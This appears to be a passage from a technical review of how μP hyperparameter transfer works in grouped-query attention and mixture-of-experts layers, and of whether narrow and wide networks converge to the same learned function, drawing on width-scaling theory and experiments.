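In grouped-query attention, r queries share one key and one value, and ordinary μP doesn't account for r. Chickering and colleagues derive a correction from the sizes of the matrices. With sharing, the matrix that produces the keys has n columns but only n/r rows. If its entries start at size 1/√n, its spectral norm is about 1 + 1/√r. An Adam update with learning rate η has a norm of about ηn/√r. Keeping the two in proportion gives

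η = (1 + √r)/(2n)

where the 2 makes the rule agree with ordinary μP at r = 1. The matrix for the values follows the same rule, and the weight decay setting changes by the inverse factor. With r = 4, as in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, these two matrices need a learning rate 1.5 times as high as μP's. With r = 12, as in Cohere's Command R+, they need one 2.2 times as high.

The starting size stays at 1/√n, which required a change to the spectral condition. Copying the keys r times multiplies the matrix's largest stretch by √r, but typical inputs almost never point in the directions it stretches most. Chickering and colleagues therefore measure the copied matrix by its average stretch over random inputs.

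In tests with r from 1 to 12, the correction brought the best learning rates much closer together. The results became noisier as the number of separate keys and values fell, and the correction can't remove this noise. Chickering and colleagues suggest avoiding grouped-query attention where reliable transfer is critical.

### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A mixture-of-experts layer contains M experts, each a small perceptron with nₑ hidden units. For each token, a router computes a score for every expert and selects the K experts with the highest scores. The layer's output is a weighted average of the selected experts' outputs. A model can therefore have many more parameters than it uses on any one token. Sparsity is the fraction of experts that are active, κ = K/M, and a smaller fraction means a sparser model.

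In *μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts*, Małaśnicki, Ciebiera and colleagues (2025) extended μP to these layers in the simplest way, keeping M and K fixed while widening the network and its experts together. The experts' matrices grow in both dimensions, so they follow the rules for hidden layers. The router turns n activations into a fixed number of scores, so it follows the rules for an output layer. The learning rate transferred across widths with only a slight upward drift, and a search at width 128 took less than 1/250 of the compute of a run at width 2,048. The learning rate also transferred when they left the router's parameterization unchanged, so the experiment is weak evidence for the router rule. It no longer transferred when they replaced each expert with several smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them.

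### Three levels of averaging

Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, let the number of experts grow as well. They derive a limit in which width, depth and the numbers of total and active experts all go to infinity while κ stays fixed. It has three levels of averaging:

- An expert's output is an average over the neurons inside it.
- A layer's output is an average over its active experts.
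- The network's output is an average over the units of the residual stream.

At each level, a single neuron or expert is random but depends on everything else only through averages, which become deterministic. Routing also becomes simpler, because selecting the top κ of infinitely many experts amounts to comparing each expert's score with a fixed threshold. The structure is similar to attention, with experts in place of heads.

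The network's output still becomes deterministic if the experts' width nₑ stays fixed, but it then depends on nₑ. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) sketches a similar nested average and notes that each expert reaches its own limit only if its width grows.

Jiang and colleagues keep κ fixed partly because it affects how much data each expert receives. In a batch of B tokens, the router and attention layers process all B, while each expert processes about κB. Changing κ therefore changes the effective batch size for the experts but not for the other layers.

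Their rules extend CompleteP. A router score sums n terms, so the router's Adam learning rate scales as 1/n. Each expert also has a bias that training raises when the expert receives too few tokens. This bias affects only which experts the router selects, and its learning rate stays constant. An expert's input matrix follows the usual hidden-layer rules. The expert's output matrix has a learning rate that scales as 1/nₑ and initial entries that scale as √n/nₑ. If the experts become four times as wide while n stays fixed, these entries become four times smaller. The standard rule would only halve them, and in a test it made the early loss depend on the experts' width.

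Jiang and colleagues started from a model with width 512, 8 layers and 4 experts, of which 1 was active. They mostly increased one dimension at a time, up to more than 2 billion total parameters, and trained each model on about a billion tokens. The best learning rate and initial weight scale carried over at κ = 1/4 on one dataset and 1/12 on another. The learning rate rose during the first half of each run, so these runs represent the early part of a longer one. The results depended on first tuning constant multipliers for separate groups of weights on the small model. Without this step, runs with some random seeds diverged at learning rates where others did well. When they kept one active expert and increased the total number of experts, the best learning rate no longer carried over.

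### Why μP can fail with many experts

Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, derived almost the same μP rules for Adam but reached a less favorable conclusion. They increased several dimensions together, whereas Jiang and colleagues had mostly increased one. In small image networks, larger models often did worse under μP when the number of experts grew with the width, and the best learning rate drifted. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because they had tried at least 15,625 combinations of multipliers for each rule at the smallest size.

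They trace the failure to the average over experts. Each expert starts with different random weights, so the experts' initial outputs point in unrelated directions, and their average over M experts shrinks as 1/√M. Going from 16 to 256 experts cuts it from 1/4 to 1/16 the size of a single expert's output. But the same error signal drives the updates to all the experts' output matrices, so the updates' contributions align and their average keeps its size. As experts are added, some parts of the layer's output therefore shrink relative to others. μP's requirements still hold in the limit, but a large network may need many training steps before its features change at the intended rate.

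The maximally scale-stable parameterization (MSSP) requires each of these parts to keep its size. It uses the same Adam learning rates as μP and changes only the starting weights:

- **Fixed number of experts.** The router starts at zero. This made little difference in practice.
- **More experts of fixed width.** The experts' output matrices start √M times larger, which cancels the 1/√M from averaging. Each expert's own output then grows as √M, which could cause numerical problems when M is very large.
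- **More experts that also widen.** Larger starting weights would make the gradients grow without limit here, so all experts start with the same weights, and the router makes them different during training. The shared start adds a fourth level of averaging to the theory.

With these changes, the learning rate transferred and larger models did better, both in the image networks and in language models with up to 2.5 billion parameters.

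Experts can become copies of one another, just as heads can. Vankadara and colleagues found that experts stay identical throughout training when the number of experts is fixed, the router starts at zero, and the layer uses every expert on every token. Selecting only the top K experts, or adding random noise to the router, prevents this.

### Tuning a dense model first

Peng, Dibua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complete-muE* that μP alone doesn't cover a change in sparsity, because sparsity changes how many tokens each expert processes. They argue that the scaling rules for batch size don't cover it either, because those rules assume a fixed architecture. Their method, Complete-μE, tunes an ordinary dense model and transfers the settings in two steps.

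The first step goes from the dense model to a mixture in which every expert is active. The two match if they have the same active width, Knₑ, which is the number of hidden units that process each token. Because the router's weights add up to 1, adding experts would shrink each one's contribution, so the method multiplies the routed sum by K to compensate.

The second step makes the mixture sparse. Suppose the number of active experts in a 64-expert layer falls from 64 to 8. Each expert then receives an eighth as many tokens, both per step and over the whole run. The batch rule for Adam divides the learning rate by √8 and the duration rule multiplies it by √8, so the two cancel. The noise in each expert's gradient still rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, so Peng and colleagues expect a small drift in the best settings.

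They observed such a drift in language and image-generation models with 2 to 16 active experts out of 64. They then applied settings tuned at width 128 to a language model of width 1,024 with 6.29 billion non-embedding parameters, about 0.62 billion of them active. It reached the same loss as a dense model of the same active size in less than a fifth as many steps. This shows that the transferred settings work well, but not that they are the best ones. The apparent conflict with Jiang and colleagues over sparsity may arise because Peng and colleagues checked whether broad regions of low loss overlapped, while Jiang and colleagues used only one active expert.

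The rules are more alike than they look. The table shows each one as a plain average over active experts and gives the scaling of an expert's output matrix under Adam.

| Method | Initial size of entries | Learning rate | Initial random part of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 μP proposal | 1/√nₑ | 1/nₑ | Constant, because K is fixed |
| μP with growing experts | √n/nₑ | 1/nₑ | Shrinks as 1/√K |
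| MSSP, experts of fixed width | √(M/nₑ) | 1/nₑ | Constant |
| MSSP, widening experts | 1/√nₑ, shared by all experts | 1/nₑ | Constant |
| Complete-μE | √(K/nₑ) | 1/nₑ | Constant |

All five use the same learning rate, so they disagree about the starting weights. When κ is fixed, Complete-μE scales these weights as MSSP does for experts of fixed width, although Peng and colleagues arrived at this by matching a dense model. If Vankadara and colleagues are right, this scaling would cause problems in networks where the number and width of experts grow together.

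### Which limits current models resemble

When developers widen a transformer, they usually fix the head dimension and add heads. Jiang and colleagues, for example, used a dimension of 64 at every width. Dense transformers therefore resemble the infinite-head limit, in which heads stay different from one another. Grouped-query attention weakens the resemblance, because the number of key and value heads grows more slowly than the number of query heads. Llama 3 shares each key head among 4 query heads in its 8-billion-parameter version and among 8 in its 70-billion-parameter version. Command R+ has 96 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, and an average over 8 random sets is far from deterministic.

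Mixture-of-experts models are further from their limit. According to Vankadara and colleagues, Mixtral activates 2 of its 8 experts per token, and DeepSeek-R1 activates 8 of 256. The trend toward many small experts favors the limit with fixed expert width, but the fraction of experts that are active, κ, has fallen from 1/4 to 1/32, while the theories hold it constant. *Let's Scale Step by Step* explains that adding experts without activating more of them is appealing because it increases a model's capacity without proportionally increasing the compute needed to run it. Since the number of active experts, K, stays small, each token's output is an average over only a few experts. With 8 independent experts, the random part of that average is still about 35% as large as in a single expert.

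Even in the limit, the behavior of any particular head or expert stays random. Two very wide networks with different seeds would produce nearly the same outputs, and the same share of their heads would follow any given pattern, but the third head in one need not resemble the third head in the other. Because of this randomness, a small model may contain no examples of a rare component. If 1% of heads follow some pattern, a layer with 16 independent heads has an 85% chance of containing none of them, while a layer with 1,024 heads contains about ten.

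## Do networks of different widths learn the same function?

A rare attention head that a small model lacks matters only if it changes what the model does. Researchers have compared networks of different widths by their loss, their predictions on single inputs, their internal representations and their behavior on unfamiliar inputs, and agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others. Two image classifiers that are each right on 90% of the test images can disagree on as many as 20% of them, because they may make their mistakes on different images. Two networks can also give the same answers while representing the images differently. Networks that agree on every familiar input can still behave differently on an unfamiliar one. In the game CoinRun, for example, a network that has learned to get the coin and one that has learned to go right behave differently once the coin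 is moved.

Behavior on unfamiliar inputs, which include conflict tests, bears most directly on learned goals. Most of the evidence, however, concerns familiar inputs.

### Losses, predictions and features under μP

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) conducted the founding study, *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths under μP on the same batches in the same order. They mostly used fresh data, because networks can memorize examples they see many times, which increases the differences between networks of different widths. The table gives the width beyond which the loss curves nearly coincided.

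| Dataset | Network | Length of training | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M | ResNet-18 (an 18-layer residual network) | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with heavily altered images | 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Transformer with 4 blocks | One pass | About 4,000 |

These widths are approximate. Vyas and colleagues call a property consistent if its values stay within a small interval beyond some width, but they don't specify how small. Even so, harder tasks clearly need wider networks for consistency. All three widths are within the range that developers use, since the largest GPT-3 model has a width of 12,288.

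To compare individual predictions, the team tracked the logit for the correct answer on one held-out image, or one hidden word in a sentence, throughout training. The curves for the widest networks were nearly the same. Across the test set, the typical distance from the widest network's logit shrank steadily as width grew. The widest network is only a stand-in for an infinitely wide one, so the team also compared each width with the next and found that those differences shrank too. These results are much stronger evidence than matching losses, but they cover only the correct answer's logit, so the networks could still rank the wrong answers differently.

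Internal representations are harder to compare, because a network of width 512 has units that a network of width 128 lacks. Vyas and colleagues therefore used quantities whose size doesn't depend on width. One is the feature kernel, a table with an entry for every pair of inputs x and x′:

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ hᵢ(x) hᵢ(x′)

Here hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i on input x. A large entry means the layer represents the two inputs similarly. The kernels of trained ResNets became more alike as width grew, and even their fine details matched.

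The team also plotted the distribution of preactivations, the inputs to the nonlinearity, across the units of a layer. Before training, the distribution was a bell curve, as theory predicts. In the ResNets, training shifted the distribution and changed its shape, but the new shape was nearly the same at every width, as the Tensor Programs and mean-field theories predict.

Both comparisons pooled eight ResNets with different random starting weights at each width, which removes much of the variation that a single narrow network would show. In the transformers, attention matrices, which record how much each token attends to every other, also converged. But the wider transformers had larger heads and the same number of them, whereas developers usually add heads of a fixed size, so this result applies less directly to current models.

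Training also looked similar across widths. The sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss, rose to about the same level at every width and then fluctuated around it. With a high learning rate and batches of 32 images, the loss jumped up and down from step to step, and early in training these jumps matched across widths.

On ImageNet and in language modeling, the narrower networks gradually fell behind later in training. The test images and sentences also came from the same datasets as the training examples, so these results are little evidence of how the networks would behave on a conflict test.

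### Why the agreement depends on feature learning

Vyas and colleagues repeated the language experiment under SP. The learning rate was too high for the widest transformers, which barely learned. Among the rest, predictions didn't move steadily toward those of the widest network. The team used one learning rate at all widths, so tuning it separately for each might have removed some of the disagreement.

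In a second, more informative comparison, the team trained small image networks on CIFAR-10 under μP and under the kernel rule, with the two rules set to coincide at width 128. Under the kernel rule, wider networks learned more slowly and did worse. Both families have an infinite-width limit, but the μP networks came close to theirs at much smaller widths.

The difference arises because widening a network under the kernel rule makes it lazier, while μP keeps the strength of feature learning constant. To test whether laziness changes the function a network learns, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, compared pairs of μP networks, trained on fresh data, whose output multipliers gave them different strengths of feature learning. For each held-out example, which again resembled the training data, they plotted one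 network's output for the correct class against the other's. If two networks have learned the same function, all the points lie on the diagonal. Two lazy networks agreed almost perfectly, and two networks with strong feature learning agreed well by the end of training, but a lazy network and a feature-learning one did not agree well. Two networks can therefore learn different functions from the same data because they train in different regimes.

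Stronger feature learning also brings finite networks closer to their limit. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023), Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate how far the kernels and predictions of finite μP networks fluctuate around their infinite-width values. In two-layer networks and deep linear networks, strong feature learning raises the signal-to-noise ratio because the part of the kernel that training builds, which all initializations share, outgrows the part that varies between them. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) had already found the same pattern in experiments that varied the output multiplier. The final kernels of networks with different random seeds differed less as width increased and as feature learning became stronger.

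Haas and colleagues measured how quickly a toy model with two sets of weights converges as its width grows from 64 to 65,536. Under μP, the distance between a finite network and its infinite-width limit shrank roughly as n^−0.45, where n is the width, so making the network 16 times wider reduced the distance by a factor of about 3.5. Networks converged more slowly under SP and the kernel rule, though the researchers caution that squared error may have put SP at a disadvantage by forcing it into the kernel regime.

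Another kind of evidence comes from metanetworks, which are neural networks that predict properties of other networks from their weights. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* trained metanetworks on the weights of narrow networks and then applied them to much wider, independently initialized ones. When both the narrow and wide networks were trained under μP, predictions stayed reliable at up to 42 times the original width. They were much less reliable under SP. The patterns the metanetwork used in the narrow μP networks' weights were evidently still present in the wide ones. But the paper also redesigned the metanetwork to ignore differences that come only from duplicating units, and this improved its predictions under both parameterizations.

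### Evidence from larger language models

Later studies compare language models much larger than the transformers of 2023, though mostly without μP. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, asked whether two models find the same pieces of text hard. Let L(θ, d) be the loss of a model with weights θ on token d. Relative generalization invariance holds between two models, θ and θ′, if for any two tokens d and d′

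L(θ, d) − L(θ, d′) = L(θ′, d) − L(θ′, d′)

Equivalently, one model's loss exceeds the other's by the same amount on every token. For example, if one model has losses of 2.1 and 3.6 on two tokens, a slightly better model might have 2.0 and 3.5.

Real models satisfy this only approximately. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely they do so using a concordance score, which equals 1 when the losses differ only by a constant. They counted any score above 0.95 as agreement. They trained GPT-style models with 124 million parameters on web text with six optimizers, choosing learning rates by grid search rather than μP. After about 2,000 steps, every optimizer's score against Adam was above 0.95, even when the models had started from different random weights. The agreement also held between models of width 768 and 384, but failed between widths 768 and 64.

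Changing the training data had a much larger effect. When one model learned from web text and another from academic papers or computer code, the score stayed below 0.95 throughout, although both had the same starting weights and optimizer. A proxy with the target's width but different training data may therefore be a worse guide than a narrower one trained on the target's data.

The result across widths is less detailed than the definition suggests. The main experiments average the loss over groups of 1,024 tokens, which can hide disagreements on individual tokens. The token-level experiments compare only networks trained with different optimizers from the same starting weights.

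We should also expect some agreement because a rare surname is harder for any competent model to predict than the word "of". Zhang and colleagues argue against this explanation by optimizing a model directly on each token, which drove the loss down to about 0.001, compared with about 3.5 in ordinary training. This isn't convincing, since a model can memorize a token that nobody could have predicted from the preceding text. The failures at width 64 and with different data are better evidence that the agreement isn't automatic.

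Models can also have matching losses without matching features. As training went on, the hidden activations of models trained with different optimizers became less similar, even though their relative losses converged. However, this comparison was unit by unit, and two networks can hold the same information in different combinations of units. Comparing feature kernels would not show such a difference.

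Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, compared how models of different sizes respond to a change in their training data. They trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on each of ten training sets and measured every model's loss on six test sets. Six of the training sets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from data selection methods. If small and large models respond alike, a training set that gives the small model a low loss on a test set should do the same for the large one.

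Models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with the largest models, which had 13 times as many parameters and trained on 13 times as much data, using about 175 times as much compute. The smallest models had 40 million parameters and used 1/370 as much compute as the largest. They still correlated well with the largest models on four of the six tests, but poorly on the two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA.

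On HellaSwag and COPA, two tests of everyday reasoning, some small models did no better than random guessing, yet their losses rose and fell with the large model's across training sets. Researchers studying small models should therefore look at the probabilities the models assign as well as the answers they choose.

Khaddaj and colleagues don't use μP, and they train larger models for longer. Several of their tests differ considerably from the training data, so the study covers less familiar inputs than the image experiments do. But a high correlation means only that changing the data moves the models' losses in the same direction, not that the models make the same predictions. A small model can be much worse on every question and still correlate perfectly with a large one.

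The team found something similar in image networks when they estimated how much each training image had helped or harmed the prediction on a given test image. Estimates from ImageNet networks 1,000 times smaller than the largest one predicted the largest network's behavior nearly as well as its own estimates did (0.19 versus 0.21, where 1 is perfect). Both scores are low, so this shows only that the small networks lose little of the information that current methods can extract.

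Small language models also differ from large ones in a consistent direction. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters to n-gram predictors, which guess the next word from how often short sequences of words occur. All the models went through the same phases, first resembling predictors that use only word frequencies and later resembling those that use up to four preceding words. But at the end of training, small models still followed the simpler predictors more closely than large models did. This suggests that when a short context and a longer one favor different next words, a small model will lean further toward the word favored by the short one. The models differ in much more than width, so the result isn't a test of μP.

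### Two networks of the same size

Differences between widths are hard to interpret without knowing how much two networks of the same width differ. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how 67 language models spread their attention over the tokens of 850 documents. The average agreement was 0.89 for models of different sizes from the same family and 0.82 for models that differed only in their random seed. Models from different labs, trained on different data, scored 0.76. A control that compared attention on two different documents scored about 0.01. Changing the size seems to matter no more than changing the seed, but the two groups contain different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The study also doesn't test μP, since its models come from many developers.

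Theory predicts that the variation due to random starting weights shrinks as networks widen. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, found that the total variation between training runs needn't shrink. They trained several hundred image generators in four sizes on ImageNet, using μP to carry the learning rate from one size to another. They scored each generator by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones. The score varied by 1–2% of its average at every size between runs that differed only in random seed.

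This doesn't contradict the theory. The random seed also determined the order of the training images and the noise the training method adds at every step, and μP gives no reason to expect their effects to vanish with width. In one of the smaller models, varying only the starting weights produced 67% as much spread as varying everything, compared with 77% for only the noise and 51% for only the data order. (The percentages add to more than 100 because standard deviations don't add.) Dufour and colleagues didn't measure whether the part due to starting weights shrinks in larger models.

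They also cite work showing that separately trained image generators produce nearly the same image from the same input noise. Small differences in individual images can therefore add up to a measurable difference in an overall score. Networks with the same overall score can also differ on individual images.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Models tend to agree less as the inputs move away from the training data. Zhang and colleagues took models trained on web text and tested them on other kinds of text. The concordance score remained high on a different collection of web pages. It was lower on academic papers and code, although it generally rose there with more training. The models showed no clear agreement on random strings of tokens. These tests compared optimizers and attention designs, not widths, but there is no obvious reason to expect better agreement across widths. *Emergent Structure in the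 Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* also reports that models agree less on generated text than on natural text.

Average results can also hide differences between models on individual test items. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the losses of models with 57 million and 760 million parameters moved together on the great majority of HellaSwag items but much less reliably on SQuAD items.

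Even with identical losses on unfamiliar text, two models could make different choices, because the loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If two models give that token a probability of 0.6, one may put most of the remaining 0.4 on a second token and the other may put it on a third, with the same loss. Relative generalization invariance has the same limit. A constant loss gap of 0.07 means that the better model gives each token that occurred a probability about 7% higher. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the extra probability has to come from tokens that didn't occur, and the invariance doesn't specify which. To find out whether width changes a model's choice on a conflict test, researchers have to compare the probabilities of both answers.

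## When and why do narrow and wide networks come apart?

Under μP, networks of different widths agree closely early in training, and then the narrower ones fall behind. The reason lies in the neural tangent kernel, which sets how far a small training step on one input moves the output on another:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′)

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output on input x with respect to all the weights. Under μP, K changes as the network learns features, but in an infinitely wide network it changes in the same way for every random initialization.

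### Fluctuations and shifts at finite width

At width n, the kernel varies by about 1/√n from one initialization to the next, and its average over initializations differs from that infinite-width path by about 1/n. In *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, Bordelon and Pehlevan derive both effects by expanding around the infinite-width limit in powers of 1/n. In deep networks, each layer adds its own fluctuations to those from earlier layers.

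Random fluctuations between networks can by themselves shift the average error. Suppose the error on a task shrinks as e^(−Kt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, and K is 1 in an infinitely wide network. At width 256, let half the networks have K = 1 + 1/16 and the other half K = 1 − 1/16. At t = 2, the infinitely wide network has an error of 0.1353, while the narrow networks have errors of 0.1194 and 0.1534. The narrow networks' average, 0.1364, is slightly higher than 0.1353 because a lower K raises the error more than an equally higher K reduces it. At width 4,096, where K differs from 1 by only 1/64, the spread is 4 times smaller and the excess in the average is 16 times smaller.

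The fluctuation produces finite-width variance and the shift produces finite-width bias. If the infinitely wide network has error e, and a network of width n adds a random part of typical size a/√n and a shift of b/n, the average squared error is about

(e + b/n)² + a²/n ≈ e² + (2eb + a²)/n

Bias and variance both change the loss by an amount proportional to 1/n, so plotting loss against width can't separate them. Averaging the outputs of E networks can, because it divides the variance term a²/n by E and leaves the bias term unchanged. When Vyas and colleagues used this method on ImageNet, three networks were enough, and a fourth and fifth hardly changed the loss.

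### Many narrow networks don't make a wide one

Vyas and colleagues found that averaging narrow networks helped, but bias was much larger than variance, and a single wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. The bias was also larger on harder tasks. Researchers who use small models to predict large ones can therefore train many with different seeds to see how much chance affects the result, but even if the small models all behave alike, a large model may behave differently.

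Bordelon and Pehlevan found the same pattern in six-layer image networks trained on CIFAR-10, with eight networks at each width. Ensembles of narrow networks learned more slowly than ensembles of wide ones. Rescaling time by each width's fitted learning speed made the ensembles' training losses coincide, so a large part of the bias in that experiment was a delay. The delay also distorts comparisons of variance. The wide networks varied more between seeds at the same training step because they were further along, but they varied less at the same training accuracy.

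A small error in the kernel can become a large error in the output because it acts at every step. If the average kernel at width n is K − c/n, the remaining error after time t is

e^(−(K − c/n)t) = e^(−Kt) × e^(ct/n)

With c = 1, a network of width 256 has 4% more error than the limit at t = 10 and 48% more at t = 100. At width 4,096, the excess is 0.2% at t = 10 and 2.5% at t = 100. The time the gap takes to reach a given percentage is therefore proportional to width. Vyas and colleagues saw the same qualitative pattern on ImageNet and in language modeling, where wider networks stayed on the common loss curve for longer.

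The 1/n theory fails late in training, however. After two passes through ImageNet and one through Wikitext-103, the training losses closely fit

loss = D + C n^−β

where D is the loss at infinite width. The theory predicts β = 1 for every task, but the fitted exponents differed between the two tasks and were significantly different from 1. Corrections of higher order, which the theory normally neglects, probably matter by then. No theory yet predicts these exponents, so a developer has to measure how quickly extra width closes the gap on each task.

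The fits strengthen the case that a limit exists, because a power law with an exponent well above zero converges. Shrinking differences between successive widths are not enough on their own, since the loss could still drift without settling, just as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows forever even though its terms shrink.

### Slowly learned directions

To explain the bias, Vyas and colleagues split the task into the kernel's eigenvectors, which are patterns of outputs over the inputs. With a fixed kernel and squared error, the network learns each pattern independently, at a rate given by its eigenvalue λ. If pattern k makes up a share pₖ of the task, the loss is

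L(t) = p₁e^(−2λ₁t) + p₂e^(−2λ₂t) + …

Width could change how fast a network learns each pattern or how much of the task lies along each pattern. In three-layer perceptrons that learned a quadratic polynomial of five inputs in the kernel regime, the eigenvalues of the average kernel were nearly the same at every width. The eigenvectors differed, and in narrower networks more of the task lay along patterns with small eigenvalues, which the network learns more slowly.

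Suppose two patterns have rates of 1 and 0.1 at every width. For a wide network, 95% of the task lies in the fast pattern and 5% in the slow one. For a narrow network, the split is 90% and 10%.

| Training time | Loss, wide network | Loss, narrow network | Narrow ÷ wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.827 | 0.835 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.204 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.037 | 2.00 |

The two networks are almost indistinguishable at first because both are mostly learning the fast pattern. Once they have learned it, only the slow pattern remains, and the narrow network has twice as much of it left to learn. Averaging many narrow networks doesn't help, because the average kernel itself has the worse split.

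Training the narrow network for longer doesn't make the two equivalent either. The narrow network reaches the wide network's loss of 0.170 at about time 1.15 instead of 1, but the slow pattern then accounts for 47% of its remaining error, compared with 24% for the wide network. Two networks with the same loss can therefore have learned different parts of the task. If the rule that decides a conflict test lies in a slow pattern, the narrow network will have learned less of it.

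The evidence for this account is weaker in realistic networks. Vyas and colleagues took the final kernels of their ResNets trained on CIFAR-5M and calculated how fast a model with each kernel held fixed would learn the task. Wider networks had slightly better kernels, again because of the shares and not the eigenvalues. But the actual kernels changed throughout training, and the networks used cross-entropy loss. Strong feature learning can also reduce the effect.

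### Repeated data

The comparisons so far mostly used fresh or heavily altered data. When Vyas and colleagues instead trained repeatedly on 200,000 images from CIFAR-5M, neither the bias nor the variance of the training loss approached zero, even in the widest networks they could train. The training losses were all close to zero, so the researchers used a logarithmic scale to plot them. The gaps were large relative to the losses but small in absolute terms. On test images, both bias and variance approached zero as width grew.

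Wrong labels made the disagreement worse. When the team trained networks on 50,000 images with noise in half the labels, the networks overfit and their results differed greatly between widths. Some ensembles of narrow networks did better on test images than ensembles of wider ones. The researchers suspect that such reversals happen only when networks train repeatedly on the same data. They also trained a more modern image network on ImageNet with the usual many passes over the data. The loss curves for different widths stayed together for about five passes, then separated sharply as the networks overfit.

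Even in a two-layer linear network, the effect of finite width depends on the amount of training data. Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate that, for width n and P training examples, bias changes the training loss by about 1/n. Variance changes it by about P/n, because each example's error fluctuates separately and the fluctuations add up. At width 4,096, the variance term is about 1/64 with 64 examples and about 1 with 4,096 examples, where the expansion in 1/n breaks down. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) describes the kernels in this regime as random matrices whose eigenvalues differ significantly from those of the infinite-width limit. This is compatible with the stable eigenvalues that Vyas and colleagues found, because they averaged kernels over several networks.

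### How fast networks approach the limit

In Haas and colleagues' toy model, the distance from the limit shrank roughly as n^−0.45 under μP, close to the 1/√n that theory predicts for a single network. The model has no nonlinearity, and under μP the equations for its output and kernel don't contain the width. A narrow network therefore differs from the limit only because of its random starting values, which vary so much that the measured exponents were still noisy after averaging over 100 seeds.

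The researchers also had to start each infinitely wide model from the same output as the finite network they compared it with. When they drew the two starting outputs independently, only the μP networks converged. Under SP and the kernel rule, the untrained output stays random at any width, so two very wide networks can start with very different outputs. Even under μP, the differences between one small network and one large one may come mostly from their random seeds.

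Zhang and Hayou (2026), in *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks*, studied width and depth together, using the 1/√L block multiplier. They proved that after any fixed number of steps, T, the typical error is at most

C_T (1/√n + 1/√L)

where n is the width, L is the depth, and C_T depends on T. The network therefore approaches the same limit whichever dimension grows faster. They credit Chaintron and colleagues with proving a similar result for the 1/L multiplier.

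The bound requires gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update. Without it, typical networks still converge, but rare initializations produce updates so large that the average squared output after one step grows without limit as the network deepens.

In 15-step experiments, the error due to width stayed close to 1/√n, while the error due to depth soon fell roughly as 1/L. As in Bordelon and colleagues' image networks, adding layers stopped helping once the error due to width dominated.

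### Training that lengthens as models grow

The standard proof assumes that any difference between a network and its infinite-width limit can grow by a constant factor per unit of time, so the width needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows exponentially with training time. For a network with one hidden layer of width n, the squared difference in outputs after time t is at most about e^(Ct)/n, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. If C is 1, extending the same guarantee from t = 5 to t = 10 requires about 148 times the width.

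This is a worst case, and differences can also shrink. Bordelon and Pehlevan studied a two-layer network trained on one example with a learning rate so high that the kernel rose to the edge of stability and then oscillated. The variance between initializations fell during training, even after the oscillations began.

Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, replaced the exponential requirement with a polynomial one. Under certain conditions, a width polynomial in the number of inputs and the training time is enough for the network to follow the limit until it has learned the target. The target must itself be a small network, and the loss must curve upward around each of its neurons, so that a nearby neuron of the trained network settles there. Disturbing one neuron must also have little effect on the others on average,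 and this effect must be smaller the longer training takes. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna don't think all these conditions are necessary.

*Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks* (Glasgow and Bruna, 2026) proves a bound that holds for all time when the infinitely wide network learns quickly enough. With squared error, the force on each neuron is roughly proportional to the square root of the excess loss, which is the loss above the lowest achievable value. If the total of this square root over all training time t is finite, the neurons soon almost stop moving, and small differences have little opportunity to grow. The total is finite when the excess loss falls faster than 1/t².

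Both theorems cover only networks with one hidden layer, and the second theorem's condition is hard to meet. A language model's loss falls much more slowly than 1/t², so the second theorem might not apply to language models even if it were extended to deep networks.

Vyas and colleagues tested convergence only with training time held fixed, and they caution that their results don't cover limits in which training lengthens as networks widen. Developers do train wider models for longer. At a fixed depth, a language model that is 16 times wider has about 256 times as many parameters, so under the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, it needs about 256 times as much data. With the same batch size, it also needs about 256 times as many steps. If the learning rate falls as one over the square root of the amount of data, it drops to one sixteenth, and the learning rate times the number of steps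 grows 16-fold.

In the simple formula for accumulated kernel error, the gap from the limit depends on t/n, and here both t and n have grown by a factor of 16. The wide model would therefore finish training no closer to its own limit, in percentage terms, than the narrow model did after its shorter run. This estimate is rough because the formula assumes a constant kernel error and plain gradient descent. The theorem that lets training lengthen with width covers a linear network and requires the number of steps to grow more slowly than √n, so it doesn't apply here. It is unknown whether language models get closer to their infinite-width limits as developers scale them up.

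## Can new behavior appear at scale if wide networks converge to a limit?

Researchers call an ability emergent if small language models lack it and it appears abruptly in larger ones. Emergence would make small models a poor early warning, because every model tested so far could lack a dangerous ability that the next one has. The convergence of wide networks under μP seems reassuring, since networks that approach a common limit should eventually stop showing new behavior as they get wider.

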